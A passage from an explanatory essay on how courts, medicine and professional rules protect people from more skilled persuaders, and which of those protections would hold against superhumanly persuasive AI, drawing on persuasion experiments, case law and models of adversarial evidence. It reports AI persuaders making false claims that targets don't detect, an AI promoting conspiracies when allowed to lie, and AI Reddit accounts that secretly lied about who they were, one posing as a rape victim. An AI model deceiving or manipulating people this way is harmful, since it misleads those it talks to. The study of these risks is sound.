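# How courts, medicine and professions protect people from more skilled persuaders, and what would carry over to AI

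## Why unequal skill in arguing is a problem, and what a safeguard relies on

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or chooses. The persuader is the person or AI system making the attempt, and the target is the person they are trying to persuade. Some people, such as trial lawyers, expert witnesses, surgeons, financial advisers and sales representatives, persuade for a living and are far better at it than the people they address. Courts, medicine and the professions have built protections against that imbalance, from opposing counsel to the right to cancel a doorstep sale, but they designed them for human persuaders. AI systems now persuade too, and it is an open question which of the protections would work against a superhumanly persuasive AI, meaning one that changes minds more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions.

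Suppose a nineteen-year-old woman is in hospital with her leg in traction, a few days after another driver hit her car. Three people visit her in one afternoon. A surgeon wants her to agree to an operation. An agent for the other driver's insurer has brought a cheque and a release, a document giving up any further claim. A lawyer offers to take her case for a third of whatever she recovers. She has never had any of these conversations before, but each visitor has had theirs hundreds of times, knows which worry she will raise next and has an answer ready.

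The afternoon is a composite of real cases. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a lawyer got an 18-year-old in traction to sign a fee agreement. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal decision, Justice Fleming retells the case of a patient in a cast who signed a release after an agent had spent two hours persuading her. But none of the three visitors need be acting in bad faith. The operation may save the leg, the cheque may be fair, and the lawyer may get her much more than the cheque. If she ignored everyone who argues better than she does, she would lose the good advice along with the bad.

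### Skill, knowledge, interest and pressure

Four separate things put her at a disadvantage. They usually arrive together, which makes it easy to treat them as one.

Skill in argument is the ability to move a particular listener with words, by choosing points, ordering them and anticipating objections. Superior knowledge is knowing more about the subject itself. A surgeon may have a great deal of knowledge and very little skill in argument. Plato's *Gorgias*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1925, has the classic illustration. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he has gone with his brother and other doctors to patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when the doctor could not. He also claims that if a rhetorician and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the rhetorician would get it. The same skill that helps the doctor treat a patient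 in the first case would, in the second, lead the city to appoint a physician who doesn't know medicine.

A persuader has a conflict of interest when they gain from the target's agreement, whether or not agreeing is good for the target. The agent's employer saves money if the target signs, the lawyer earns a fee, and the surgeon may too if the hospital pays by the operation. This doesn't require bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a lawyer who goes looking for clients may judge their claims less well, even unintentionally, because the lawyer's own income is at stake.

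Pressure is anything that makes it hard to say "let me think about it", such as haste, fear, pain, or somebody who won't leave. The patient in the cast signed to end the interview, and going by Fleming's account, nobody had convinced her of anything.

Of the four, skill does the least visible damage, because listeners treat it as evidence. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. Much of what experts assert is what he calls esoteric, meaning that it belongs to the specialty and outsiders cannot check it. Outsiders also struggle to judge whether the evidence, if true, would support the conclusion. So laypeople judge indirectly, by how the argument goes. If one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves points unanswered, they infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman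 thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but he is much warier of relying on speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

Inferring knowledge from skill in arguing works only if the two go together, as they somewhat do in human persuaders. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders won people over 59% of the time when they argued for the true answer and 34% when they argued for the false one, against 81% and 71% for the AI systems measured. The comparison is rough, because the humans took part in only one of the experiments that make up the AI figures. Still, arguing for the false answer lowered the humans' success rate by 25 percentage points and the AI systems' by only 10. A language model answers quickly and fluently whichever side it argues, so listeners can't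 infer knowledge from its fluency.

### Why a persuader who only argues may slip through

Most human safeguards address unequal knowledge, conflicts of interest and pressure, but mostly leave skill itself alone. The clearest example is the law of undue influence, which lets a court undo a will, gift or contract that one person pushed another into.

English judges allow people to persuade someone making a will, but not to coerce them. In *Rea v Rea*, Lord Justice Newey (2024) cites a Victorian jury direction that treats persuasion and appeals to affection or pity as legitimate, because a person making a will "may be led but not driven". Anyone challenging the will must prove that somebody used their power to overbear the will-maker, not just that they had it. Newey adds that judges will commonly start from the view that undue influence is improbable, since people hoping to inherit are more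 likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion than on force.

Californian contract law goes further on paper. Fleming reasons that the match is just as uneven when extraordinary force meets a normal person as when ordinary force meets a weak one. That could have been written about a superhumanly persuasive AI. But the same opinion defines undue influence as persuasion that overcomes the will "without convincing the judgment", and concedes that courts have rarely taken a bargain away from someone who persuaded without misrepresenting anything. It then lists seven signs of excess:

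- an unusual time
- an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- heavy emphasis on what delay will cost
- several persuaders against one target
- no outside adviser for the target
- a claim that there is no time to consult one

All seven concern the circumstances. How good the arguments were doesn't come into it.

The rules for lawyers are similar. The U.S. Supreme Court let a state punish a lawyer for soliciting a client at the client's bedside, mostly because the client was distressed, was pressed for an immediate answer, and had no chance to reflect or hear from someone else. The Court also thought the approach was worse because a lawyer is "a professional trained in the art of persuasion".

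The gap reflects principle as well as habit. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) separate rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents the facts. They report that the standard view in medical ethics has been that rational persuasion is always permissible, because it treats the listener as someone who can reason. Rules for AI are adopting the same exemption. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act distinguish prohibited manipulation from "lawful persuasion", in which a system may appeal to reason and emotion so long as it explains its objectives and how it works.

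The insurer's agent could instead use skill without pressure. He visits the young woman at home, at a reasonable hour, three weeks after the crash. He tells her who pays him and says she can take as long as she likes and show the papers to anyone. Everything he tells her is true, including that lawsuits drag on, juries are unpredictable, lawyers take a third, and the money would be in her account by Friday. He even mentions that she may need a second operation one day, but does so early and briefly, when it will affect her decision least. She thinks it over for a week and signs. Hardly any of Fleming's signs are present, and the week's delay has changed nothing, because waiting is much better at countering haste than at weakening a conclusion she believes she reached herself.

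Weighing true reasons protects a listener only if she can find what is missing from them, and she can't when the persuader is much more skilled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny, which implies that nothing has gone wrong when a listener weighs true reasons and is convinced. But El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can end in harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact. In their example, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. A skilled persuader with an interest in the outcome can create that sort of ignorance just by choosing what to emphasize.

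A persuader who only argues is an idealisation. El-Sayed and colleagues say that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to tell the two apart. Plenty of AI persuasion will involve falsehood or emotional leverage, which existing rules already address to some extent. Pure argument is the harder test because people have made the fewest rules for it.

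### What the safeguards act on

They did make some, and it helps to sort the safeguards by the part of the encounter that each one changes.

- Some even out the advocates: in an adversarial procedure, a trial in which each party gathers and presents its own case and a judge or jury decides between them, both sides can bring a skilled persuader.
- Others change the person who decides, as in an inquisitorial procedure, a trial in which the judge leads the gathering of evidence and the questioning, so that less depends on the lawyers' performance.
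- Rules of evidence limit what anyone may say to a judge or jury, and judges can refuse to hear an expert whose methods are unsound.
- The law puts duties on some persuaders by making them fiduciaries, people legally bound to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest.
- Informed consent adds to the target's information by obliging the surgeon to explain what matters to the decision, and independent advice adds to it by bringing in someone with no stake in the outcome and no tie to the persuader.
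- Bans on solicitation, where a professional seeking business approaches someone who did not ask, cut off access to the target; insurers' agents face similar limits in New York, whose statute *Entering hospital to negotiate settlement or obtain release or statement* generally keeps them from a patient's bedside for the first 15 days after an injury, and in Kansas, where the Kansas Legislature's *Settlement or release of liability; limitations; disavowal of agreement* (2016) sets 14.
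- Cooling-off periods give the target time, either to cancel a decision or to wait before making it.
- And where one side floods the target with messages, as drug companies do when they send representatives to doctors, a health service can supply opposing messages by sending visitors of its own.

Few of the listed safeguards deal with unequal skill in arguing. Limits on access and waiting periods deal with pressure, fiduciary duties with conflicts of interest, and informed consent with gaps in knowledge. Only opposing advocates, the investigating judge and the rival visitors regularly answer an argument with another argument or with questions, though a good independent adviser does too.

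### The four conditions

All of these protections developed in response to human persuaders, and they depend on facts about those persuaders that people had little reason to write down. Four of these facts matter most. The test for each safeguard is which of the four it depends on, and whether those would still hold if the persuader were an AI.

A safeguard may rely on someone being able to hold the persuader to account. Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended the lawyer in *Ohralik*, and a suspended lawyer cannot earn a living by practising law. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems don't have reputations to worry about in the way people do, and that the law had not settled who is responsible for them. A company that runs a chatbot can be fined, but if strangers copy a model and run it on rented machines, a court may be unable to reach anyone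 responsible for it.

A safeguard may rely on a counterpart who can match or check the persuader, as when the young woman's own lawyer reads the release and tells her what her claim is worth. A good human counterpart may sometimes be enough against the AI systems measured so far. The counterpart might have to be another AI if the persuader were a stronger, hypothetical system. Burtell and Woodside suggest something like this, a system trained to spot deceptive language and warn the reader. The reader then has to decide whether to believe the warning, which is Goldman's problem again.

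Limits on human speed and reach gave people a lot of protection that was easy to overlook. An agent who spends two hours at one bedside can't spend them at another. This is the limit AI systems most clearly escape, and they don't need superhuman skill to do so. They don't tire, each conversation costs little, and they can draft many replies and send whichever one looks most persuasive. No human can match their throughput, the amount of argument a persuader can produce in a given time. A bar association or a court that copes with a few hundred complaints a year could face millions of conversations.

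Last, the target has to be able to use the protection. The teacher in *Odorizzi* said he had gone forty hours without sleep when his superiors came to his flat to get his resignation, and a right to consult a lawyer would do little for someone in that state. A good enough persuader can also undermine the target's ability to use a protection, by talking the target out of the second opinion or into waiving the waiting period.

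Few safeguards need all four conditions, so an AI that removes one won't defeat every protection. AI could even make a condition easier to meet in some respects, because a chatbot's operator can record the whole conversation. By contrast, one of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasons for a flat rule against bedside solicitation by lawyers was that often only the lawyer and the client witness the conversation, which makes it hard to prove afterwards what either said.

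## How AI compares with skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt so far to measure how well humans match an AI persuader, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Earlier studies had mostly compared AI with ordinary people recruited online. This team, from three universities and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), also recruited champion debaters and professional fundraisers, offered them cash prizes and gave them time to prepare.

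Their four experiments cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 targets. In the first three, each target rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI systems of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and targets weren't told which. The researchers measured the shift in percentage points (a move from 40 to 45 is 5 pp) and compared it with the shift among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

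The human persuaders included random laypeople, who served as a baseline, and roughly the most persuasive tenth of another 1,154 laypeople, selected through a four-round tournament. They also included competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy positions they thought they could argue best. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations asking strangers for money.

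| Persuaders | Number | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Shift in targets' views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
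| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | As above, about £10 per conversation | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The leads come from an analysis that pools the experiments, except for the lead over coached debaters, which comes from a comparison within the same experiment. On this stricter same-experiment comparison, the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 percentage points.

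Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the person they were trying to persuade, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards their messages were longer and contained 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

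An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The best human, a coached debater, was an estimated 4.0 percentage points below the AI. The researchers' main method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes a real outlier harder to spot. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates looked significantly better than the AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

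In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the target's values or careful listening than on facts, and the AI still outperformed those persuaders by 6.0 percentage points. Among targets who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

### Where the lead came from

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited a version of the AI to the debaters' message length and made it wait about as long before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of under 2 points.

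The AI's advantage over the best humans came mostly from writing more text and writing it faster. The experiment reduced length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Even when limited to 50-word messages, the AI tied with coached champions, which is still remarkable.

The researchers attribute this to what they call claim density. More words leave room for more factual claims, and more claims persuade targets more. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and once the researchers adjusted for this number, they found no clear difference between humans and AI. Targets' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much targets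 felt they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered its scores for enjoyment and for making people feel understood by only about half as much.

This evidence is good but not conclusive, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. Going by the reported increase, coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made 12, so humans may persuade a little more with each claim. The data also don't show why the number matters. Each claim might add a bit, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point the target cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility is the most worrying for a safeguard, because the target then isn't weighing the claims at all.

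### Targets barely noticed false claims

An automated system extracted the persuaders' factual claims and checked them against web searches. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether targets thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Targets felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion. Listeners had this weakness whoever was talking to them, but a persuader who makes 37 claims in 15 minutes can exploit it more.

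Some of the AI systems were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate, so a developer who trains only for persuasion will probably also get a model that makes more false claims.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. A later correction could also undo the damage. People were therefore protected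 by whoever wrote the AI's instructions and whoever supplied the correction, and hardly at all by their own judgement.

### Money, and ten months later

People can change a survey answer without giving up any money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each target a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

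Targets gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had talked about something else. This was a hard test of the claim-density approach, because earlier work had found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. Targets also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, though people who have just been convinced may rate everything about their conversation partner more highly.

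The team contacted the targets again in September 2026. Of those from the first three experiments, 2,782 rated their views again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much the donors gave when they received another £1.

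AI persuasion kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as human persuasion did, which counts against reading the fading as a sign that AI persuasion is shallow. Its effect was also still detectable after months, which is hard to explain as participants humouring the researchers. The fading protects only people who haven't yet acted. That is a reason to impose delays, since someone who signs at the end of the chat gets no benefit from it.

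### Whether it works outside the laboratory

Sceptics mostly accept these numbers but doubt that they apply to ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting anyone's attention. The best evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who volunteer for such a conversation probably don't hold their views very strongly.

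AI texting software lets a political campaign hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but few people reply. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters and about 1% replied, going by figures the organisers gave Wisconsin Public Radio. Tadepalli cites a rate of 1.7% for one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) gives a higher rate, 5% to 10%, for one AI texting firm. That rate is hard to reconcile with the firm's own totals of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, unless each person got several texts.

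*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. By this estimate AI is cheaper, but not dramatically so.

Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation, because an advertisement can't answer an objection and polls can miss for many reasons.

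A much better test is the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). Kalla gave some of the 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

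Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, cautions that the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound, and that success at this may not generalise to real donations. Linch estimates that today's AI falls between the median person and the median professional in overall persuasive ability. This is compatible with the experiments because Linch is rating a much broader ability, which includes building relationships, holding mass attention and founding ideologies as well as winning a conversation.

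Linch also reports a contrary case. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the human users, whereas the same model had ranked around the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors grade its written arguments. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. Few laboratories would allow this, so an experiment with ethical limits can understate what an AI would do without them. But even in this case, the people the accounts tried to persuade had come to the forum looking for an argument.

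Persuasion therefore has large effects when people pay attention and small ones when they don't, so the sceptics' case is less reassuring for courts and hospitals than for elections. A voter can ignore a text, but a juror has to sit through the closing speech and a patient in traction can't walk out. If she asks a chatbot whether to take the insurer's cheque, she has started the openly persuasive conversation herself. But she has far more than £1 at stake and may think harder, and she may have a doctor or a sister she trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers typing to each other, and they accept that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the target already knows, or to face-to-face settings such as courtrooms.

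### Arguing back

How much someone is persuaded also depends on how they respond. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less, using "but" and "however" less often and giving fewer reasons for their own view, and they were persuaded more.

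Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume a machine's opinions are fixed, so they listen to it instead of arguing. Arguing also reminds people why they hold a view, so they are easier to persuade when they don't do it. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It also shrank when they read a one-way message and could not reply.

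Hackenburg's targets didn't know what they were talking to, so the leads in the table probably owe little to this effect. A chatbot that openly says it is an AI might be even more persuasive, because the label may lower the target's guard. That would be a problem for rules that require chatbots to identify themselves.

Telling people the persuader's motive looks more promising. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants who saw a card before the chat disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions were persuaded less. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief general warning also helps. People who know what the persuader wants have a reason to argue, which is roughly what Tomaino found missing.

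### What this does to the four conditions

In text conversations with strangers about policy, the AI systems tested already meet the definition of superhumanly persuasive AI, at least compared with the people in those tests. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better.

The condition that AI weakens most is that persuaders have human limits on speed and reach. The AI's entire lead over the coached debaters is tied to its speed, and its reach is now limited by whether people reply.

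The results also cast doubt on the matching counterpart as a safeguard, at least one who has to out-argue an AI live and in writing. They are weaker evidence against a counterpart who only checks the other side's material. A lawyer reading an insurer's release doesn't need to be as persuasive as the insurer's chatbot if she can find the clause that matters. And in none of these experiments could anyone answer the AI in front of the person it was trying to persuade. The best humans did keep up when length and pace were capped, which gives courts some reason to value their limits on both. A hypothetical stronger system that chose its points better might win even at 50 words a message, and then a cap alone wouldn't make the two sides equal.

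People targeted by persuasion can't reliably use protections that depend on them to notice a falsehood or raise an objection. They do better when someone warns them first, at least against the AI systems tested.

Hackenburg's experiments don't weaken the case for accountability, because no persuader in them risked losing a licence or a lawsuit for saying something false. Costello's results suggest that an operator can remove much of an AI's power to mislead by insisting on accuracy. This makes accountability more important, because someone has to be able to make the operator do so.

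## Giving each side its own advocate

None of the persuasion experiments let anyone rebut the AI in front of the person it was trying to persuade. In an adversarial court, a lawyer has to persuade the judge and jury with an opponent there to respond. The hope is that two lawyers of similar skill will roughly cancel out each other's influence, so that the strength of the case decides the outcome even though jurors are no harder to persuade.

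### How a trial evens up the sides

Suppose the young woman in traction refuses the cheque and sues the other driver, whose insurer hires an experienced trial lawyer. She most needs a lawyer of her own, but the American constitutional right to one mainly covers people accused of crimes. Florida tried Clarence Earl Gideon for breaking into a pool hall and refused to appoint a lawyer for him, so he defended himself and lost. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer for defendants who face serious charges and can't afford one. Gideon had a lawyer at his retrial, and the jury acquitted him.

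Europe has a broader principle, "equality of arms", which also covers civil cases. Each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other. The leading example is *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), which arose after McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet. The campaigners couldn't get legal aid, so they defended themselves, with some volunteer help, against specialist lawyers in a trial that lasted 313 court days. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was unfair, though it didn't require states to pay for complete equality.

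Both rulings guarantee the weaker side a minimum of help but don't limit how much the stronger side can have. A rich party can still hire trial consultants, who advise lawyers on matters such as choosing jurors. The opinion article *Do Trial Consultants Spell the End of Justice* (The Jury Expert, 2015) blames the resulting inequality more on the adversarial system than on the consultants, arguing that anyone facing the same incentives would behave the same way.

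The other rules divide information and speaking time between the two sides. Before the trial, her lawyer can demand relevant documents from the other side, and in a criminal case the prosecutor must hand over evidence that helps the defence. Each side then opens its case and replies to the other's. After a witness testifies, the opposing lawyer cross-examines, and the lawyer who called the witness may then ask more questions to repair any damage. She has the burden of proof, which means she must show that the driver was probably at fault, and she loses if the jurors find both sides equally convincing.

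### Why rivals can bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the old belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. The parties in the paper can withhold information, but they can't get away with lying, because the listener can check whatever they report. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) gives the example of a seller who truthfully reports that a product meets one standard but doesn't mention that it fails a stricter one.

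A sophisticated listener may not need a second advocate. If she knows what evidence could exist and what the seller wants, she treats silence as bad news, so a seller whose product meets the stricter standard has a reason to say so. A naive listener doesn't reason this way. Adding a rival doesn't generally solve that problem, but it does if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the jurors are about to award the young woman too little, her lawyer has a reason to show them the missing evidence, and if they are about to award too much, the insurer's lawyer does. One side can gain by revealing more until the award matches what the full facts support, so the jurors reach that award without having to suspect either side of hiding anything.

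Skill in arguing plays no part in this because the assumptions rule it out. The parties must have found the facts and be able to afford to present them, the jurors must understand each fact once they see it, and somebody must want each important fact to come out. If two companies fighting over a contract are both hiding the same tax fraud, their dispute won't reveal it. The assumption that jurors will understand the facts is the most doubtful, since much of a skilled persuader's work is changing how listeners interpret facts they already have.

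### A jury that takes the evidence at face value

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) drops the assumption that jurors see through selective evidence. Its model represents the truth as the chance that a coin lands heads. Each side can pay to flip the coin as often as it likes. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads and the defendant shows only tails, but the jury treats what it sees as a random sample.

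A weak claim is like a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Suppose each side flips it 1,000 times, and one shows the jury only its heads while the other shows only its tails. The jury sees about 300 heads and 700 tails, and correctly concludes that the chance of heads is 30%. Both sides have misled the jury, but their distortions cancel because tails are easier to find.

The two sides' incentives lead them to flip the coin equally often. Here p is the true chance of heads, c is the cost of a flip, and a jury that sees H heads and T tails estimates p as H/(H+T). One more head raises the estimate by about T/(H+T)² and costs the plaintiff c/p on average. One more tail lowers it by about H/(H+T)² and costs the defendant c/(1−p) on average. If both sides have the same amount at stake, and each stops when another piece of evidence is no longer worth its cost, then T/H = (1−p)/p, and the jury's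 estimate equals p. A jury that starts with a leaning, as if it had already seen some heads, reaches the same estimate, because each new tail now moves it further and the defendant therefore looks for more of them.

The cancelling stops if one side produces no evidence, a case Froeb and Kobayashi rule out by requiring that both sides produce some. It also stops if evidence costs one side less. By the same algebra, a plaintiff who pays a tenth as much per flip will flip ten times as often. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the defendant flips it 1,000 times, the plaintiff flips it 10,000 times, and the jury sees 3,000 heads against 700 tails. All of these results are real, but the jury puts the chance of heads at 81%.

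Some kinds of bias survive even when both sides' costs are equal. In *Does jury bias matter?*, Farmer and Pecorino (2000) replied to Froeb and Kobayashi that strong jury bias also tends to worsen the quality of the cases people file. As Botelho explains, Farmer and Pecorino also changed the form of the bias, so that it multiplies the weight of one side's evidence instead of giving that side a head start. Competition then no longer removes the bias and can even make it worse. If jurors count each head double, 300 heads weigh as much as 600, and the estimate settles at 46% however many times the two sides flip.

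Superior skill in arguing probably works more like the multiplier than the head start, because a gifted advocate gets more out of every fact. A superhumanly persuasive AI could have both advantages, since it could also gather evidence more easily. People in Hackenburg's experiments may have behaved rather like the naive jury, since more claims went with more persuasion whether or not the claims were true. The coin model doesn't include false claims, because neither side can fake a head.

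Botelho points out, though, that a real court may expect one-sided reports and allow for them, in which case a party might gain by volunteering a weakness. For instance, plaintiffs often prefer to ask for a modest sum that the court will believe. But a juror can discount one-sidedness by the right amount only if she has some idea how hard each side looked for evidence.

### How much a better lawyer changes

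Measuring what lawyers contribute is difficult because good lawyers may attract easier cases, but Philadelphia's system for assigning lawyers created a natural experiment. Starting in April 1993, the public defender's office represented every fifth murder defendant too poor to hire a lawyer, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared the two kinds of lawyer using cases from 1994 to 2005.

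| Outcome | First assigned to an appointed lawyer (2,677 defendants) | First assigned to a public defender (480 defendants) | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | No clear difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11 points lower (a 19% fall) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16 points lower (a 62% fall) |
| Expected time served | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | 2.6 years less (a 24% fall) |
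| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | 21 points higher (a 76% rise) |

The estimated effects are larger than the raw differences because many defendants changed lawyers. Only 59% of those first assigned to a public defender still had one at their arraignment, and about 15% of the others had switched to one. Anderson and Heaton compared the groups by first assignment, which was effectively random, and scaled up the difference to account for the switching.

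The results for life sentences and time served are strong. The evidence for a fall in murder convictions is weaker. Before the researchers adjust for the defendants' records and charges, the fall is only 5 points and indistinguishable from zero. The official summary, *Measuring the Effect of Defense Counsel on Homicide Case Outcomes* (2012), also cautions that all these results come from one jurisdiction.

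Every defendant in the study had a lawyer, but the lawyers' quality and working conditions varied. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it didn't, plus up to $400 for each day in court, so they earned more by going to trial but not by preparing more for it. Lawyers in federal capital trials had averaged 1,889 hours per case, and two Philadelphia lawyers who worked that long would have earned about $2 an hour. Appointed lawyers also depended on judges for future appointments and for money to hire experts, and some of the people Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought judges preferred lawyers who moved cases quickly. The public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs with investigators, and could pay for experts from their own budget.

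Much of the benefit apparently came from work done outside the trial itself. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders were better at convincing clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. Public defenders may also have argued better in court, but the data can't separate better arguments from better choices about which cases to take to trial. A defendant therefore needs an advocate who prepares and gives honest advice at least as much as one who speaks well.

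Randomized trials of legal help in civil cases have given mixed results. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak reported in 2012 that an offer of help from Harvard law students made no detectable difference to whether people won their unemployment benefit appeals, though it delayed the decisions. One plausible reason is that the officials who hear these appeals ask many of the questions themselves, which leaves less for an advocate to add. In a later trial in a Massachusetts district court, about two-thirds of tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who received only limited help. A companion trial in a housing court found no clear difference.

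### Cross-examination needs an answer

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but added that a lawyer can also use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) modeled both uses mathematically in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* and found that cross-examination on its own makes decisions worse.

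In the simplest version, a plaintiff must prove her case, and searching for evidence costs money. There may be only one document, or also a second that would settle the case. If the second goes against her, she hides it. The judge knows she may be hiding a document but thinks it unlikely enough to find in her favour. The defendant's lawyer then questions her to suggest that she is hiding something, a test that honest people sometimes fail too.

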